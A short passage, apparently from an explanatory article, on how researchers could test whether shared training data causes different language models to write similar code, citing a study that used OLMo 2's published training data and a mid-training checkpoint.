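Even with complete lists of training documents, researchers would not know whether the shared documents caused the models' similar answers. Banaei and colleagues could measure the effect of exposure because OLMo 2's developer had published the training data, its order and a copy of the model from partway through training. If two developers released as much, researchers could repeat part of each model's training without the programming solutions that appear in both training sets, then check whether the models'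 programs became less alike.
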